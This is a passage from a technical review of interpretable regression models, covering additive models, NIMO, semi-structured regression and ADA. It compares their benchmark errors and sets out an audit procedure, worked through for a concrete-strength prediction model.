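where each f is a curve fitted to the data. The running example has exactly this form. Its first curve is the line x1 and its second is the parabola x2², so a reader can see the whole model in two plots, with no need for invertible stages.

*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that these plots describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. However, the effect of one input can't depend on another, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) warns that this can reduce accuracy. Designers can add a function of two inputs and show it as a heat map. With the eight inputs of the Concrete data, a model with every pair would have 8 curves and 28 heat maps, which is too many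 for most readers.

The curves of an additive model may not be unique either. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a way to explore the many additive models that fit the same data almost equally well, and notes that these models can use many different sets of inputs. Analysts should therefore retrain additive models and compare their curves, just as they should retrain and compare diffeomorphic stages.

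#### NIMO

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, combine a linear model with a neural network. They standardise the inputs, so zero is the average, and compute

prediction = β0 + sum over j of β_j · x_j · (1 + g_j(other inputs)).

The network supplies the corrections g_j, which are zero when all the other inputs are average, so the coefficient β_j is exactly the effect of x_j on an otherwise average case. For other cases, the reader also needs the corrections. For example, the model x1 · (1 + x2) has a coefficient of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, because x2 has no effect when x1 is at its average of 0. But at (1, 2), raising x2 by one raises the prediction from 3 to 4.

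In a test with ten inputs and 200 training examples, NIMO had a mean squared error of 0.197, compared with 1.188 for a mesomorphic network, 3.340 for Lasso and 5.126 for a neural additive model. But the test function had the same form as NIMO's formula, which gave NIMO an advantage.

Xu and colleagues also report that NIMO can't learn a square, because its correction for an input can't depend on that input. On x1² + x2² + x3² plus noise, its error was 5.340, about the same as Lasso's 5.307. When they added squares and products as inputs, both errors fell to 1.009, close to the noise variance of 1, so the neural network was no longer needed.

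Readable models can also rank the importance of the same inputs differently. On the Boston housing data, NIMO ranked access to major roads first among 13 inputs, Lasso ranked it fourth and a neural additive model ranked it last. Many of these inputs are correlated, so models can use different ones to make similar predictions.

#### Semi-structured regression

A semi-structured regression adds a neural network to a readable formula. If the formula and the network both receive an input, they can split its effect arbitrarily, as in deep transformation models. *deepregression* (2021), a software package for semi-structured regression, tests this problem on a small example where the outcome is 2x plus noise and the network also receives x.

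*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) removes from the network's output whatever a linear formula in the readable inputs could reproduce. The coefficient then has to account for the whole linear trend, so the trend can't be divided arbitrarily between the coefficient and the network. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) calls the readable part identified if no truly different readable part gives the same loss.

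The coefficient still depends on the sample. Suppose the true effect is x2². If the values of x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the best straight line through the parabola has a slope of 4, so the printed coefficient is 4. If they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the coefficient is 0. Each coefficient is the correct average trend in its sample, but neither gives the effect of x2 everywhere.

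The same idea can make an ADA model easier to report. An analyst can fit a linear regression to the model's predictions and treat the remainder as the correction. Two ADA models with the same predictions then get the same coefficients on a given sample, even if their internal stages differ.

#### What each model can show

| Model | What a reader gets | Can it represent x1 + x2² from x1 and x2 alone? |
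|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | One effect per input | No, it needs x2² as an input |
| Additive | One curve per input | Yes, in two plots |
| NIMO | One effect per input for an average case | No, it needs x2² as an input |
| Semi-structured | Average linear trends | Yes, but the network supplies the curve |
| ADA | A linear part and a correction for each sample | Approximately, over the range of the data |

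#### How much accuracy readable models lose

The size of the loss depends on the data. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, tests many models on the same splits. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of tuned models on two of its regression tasks. The additive model is an explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from small decision trees and can include terms for pairs of inputs.

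| Data | Linear | Additive | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of used Fiat 500 cars | 764.7 | 750.0 | 736.3 |
| Food delivery times | 8.325 | 7.424 | 7.367 |

For delivery times, the additive model achieves 94% of CatBoost's improvement over the linear model. For car prices, it achieves about half, but the three models' errors are within 4% of one another and vary by roughly 20 to 24 between splits. Neither task gives a strong reason to choose an opaque model over an additive one.

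### An audit procedure

1. **State the audience, the purpose and the question.** Decide how much accuracy the audience would give up for a readable model, in the unit of the answer, before seeing any results.
2. **Fit readable baselines.** Use the same splits as for the invertible model. Include a linear model, a linear model with the curves and ratios that experts suggest, and an additive model.
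3. **Measure the accuracy gap.** If a readable model is accurate enough, use it and stop.
4. **Ask people to predict the model's output.** *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design in which people make predictions before and after they see explanations. Include a group that never sees an explanation, because practice alone can improve predictions. Add some cases where the model is badly wrong and record whether people notice.
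5. **Remove or replace stages.** Check whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens to the output. Then retrain the remaining parts to see whether the stage was necessary.
6. **Record failures.** List the cases where the explanation missed the model's output by more than the agreed tolerance, the groups that did worse with an explanation, and the statements that changed after retraining.

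The instructions to participants need care, because people may otherwise guess the true price of a house instead of the model's output. In the house-price survey of *Incremental XAI* (2024), the tutorial told people that their goal was to understand how the AI system makes predictions, and warned that the simplified explanation might not match the system exactly. The number of participants also matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues sized their first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between two presentations, and used about 250 people for each. An audit with ten engineers would be too small to detect small effects, though it could still reveal confusion.

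Removing a stage to see its effect also needs care, because the same function can be split into stages in different ways. In the chain that subtracts 3x2² and then adds 4x2², the prediction at (1, 2) changes from 5 to 17 without the subtraction and to −11 without the addition. In a chain that instead adds ½x2² twice, removing either stage changes the prediction to 3. These results show what each stage does in one fitted model, but not how x2 affects the answer in the data.

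#### The Concrete model

Suppose an engineer wants to choose the next mix and asks how the predicted strength would change with more cement or a longer curing time. The engineer would accept 0.5 megapascals of extra error for a model that can be read directly. These choices are illustrative, because Lohr and Younes don't specify an audience or a purpose. The errors in the table come from their standard splits unless noted otherwise.

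| Audit entry | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the eight inputs | Measured | Error of 10.31 megapascals |
| ADA | Measured | Error below 5 megapascals |
| Best dense network | Measured | Error of 4.46 megapascals |
| Linear regression with the logarithm of age and the water-to-cement ratio | Missing | |
| Additive model | Missing | |
| NIMO or semi-structured regression | Missing | |
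| Predictions in a gap in the data | Measured | ADA's error is about 30% below the linear model's |
| Flow removed, remaining parts retrained | Measured | This leaves a linear model, with an error of about 10.31 |
| Flow removed, nothing retrained | Missing | |
| Explanation compared with the model's output at changed inputs | Missing | |
| Agreement between stages after retraining | Missing | |
| People predicting the model's output | Missing | |
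| People noticing the model's mistakes | Missing | |
| Record of failed explanations | Missing | |

The measured entries show that a linear formula in the original inputs is not enough. They don't show that the data require a deformation, because nobody has reported the errors of the other readable models on these splits. Errors published for other splits can't be used for this comparison, since a different set of test samples may be easier to predict.

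The engineer should start with the additive model and the linear model that uses the logarithm of age, because both are quick to fit. If either model's error is within 0.5 megapascals of ADA's, the audit can end there. Otherwise, the engineer should next compare the explanation with the model's output at changed inputs, which needs no participants.

A test on people could then compare ADA's linear part and correction with the curves of an additive model. The two models make different predictions, which could distort the comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this by choosing apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, and an engineer could choose concrete mixes in the same way. The test should also include a few unusual mixes whose strength ADA predicts badly, to see whether the explanation makes those errors easier or harder to notice.
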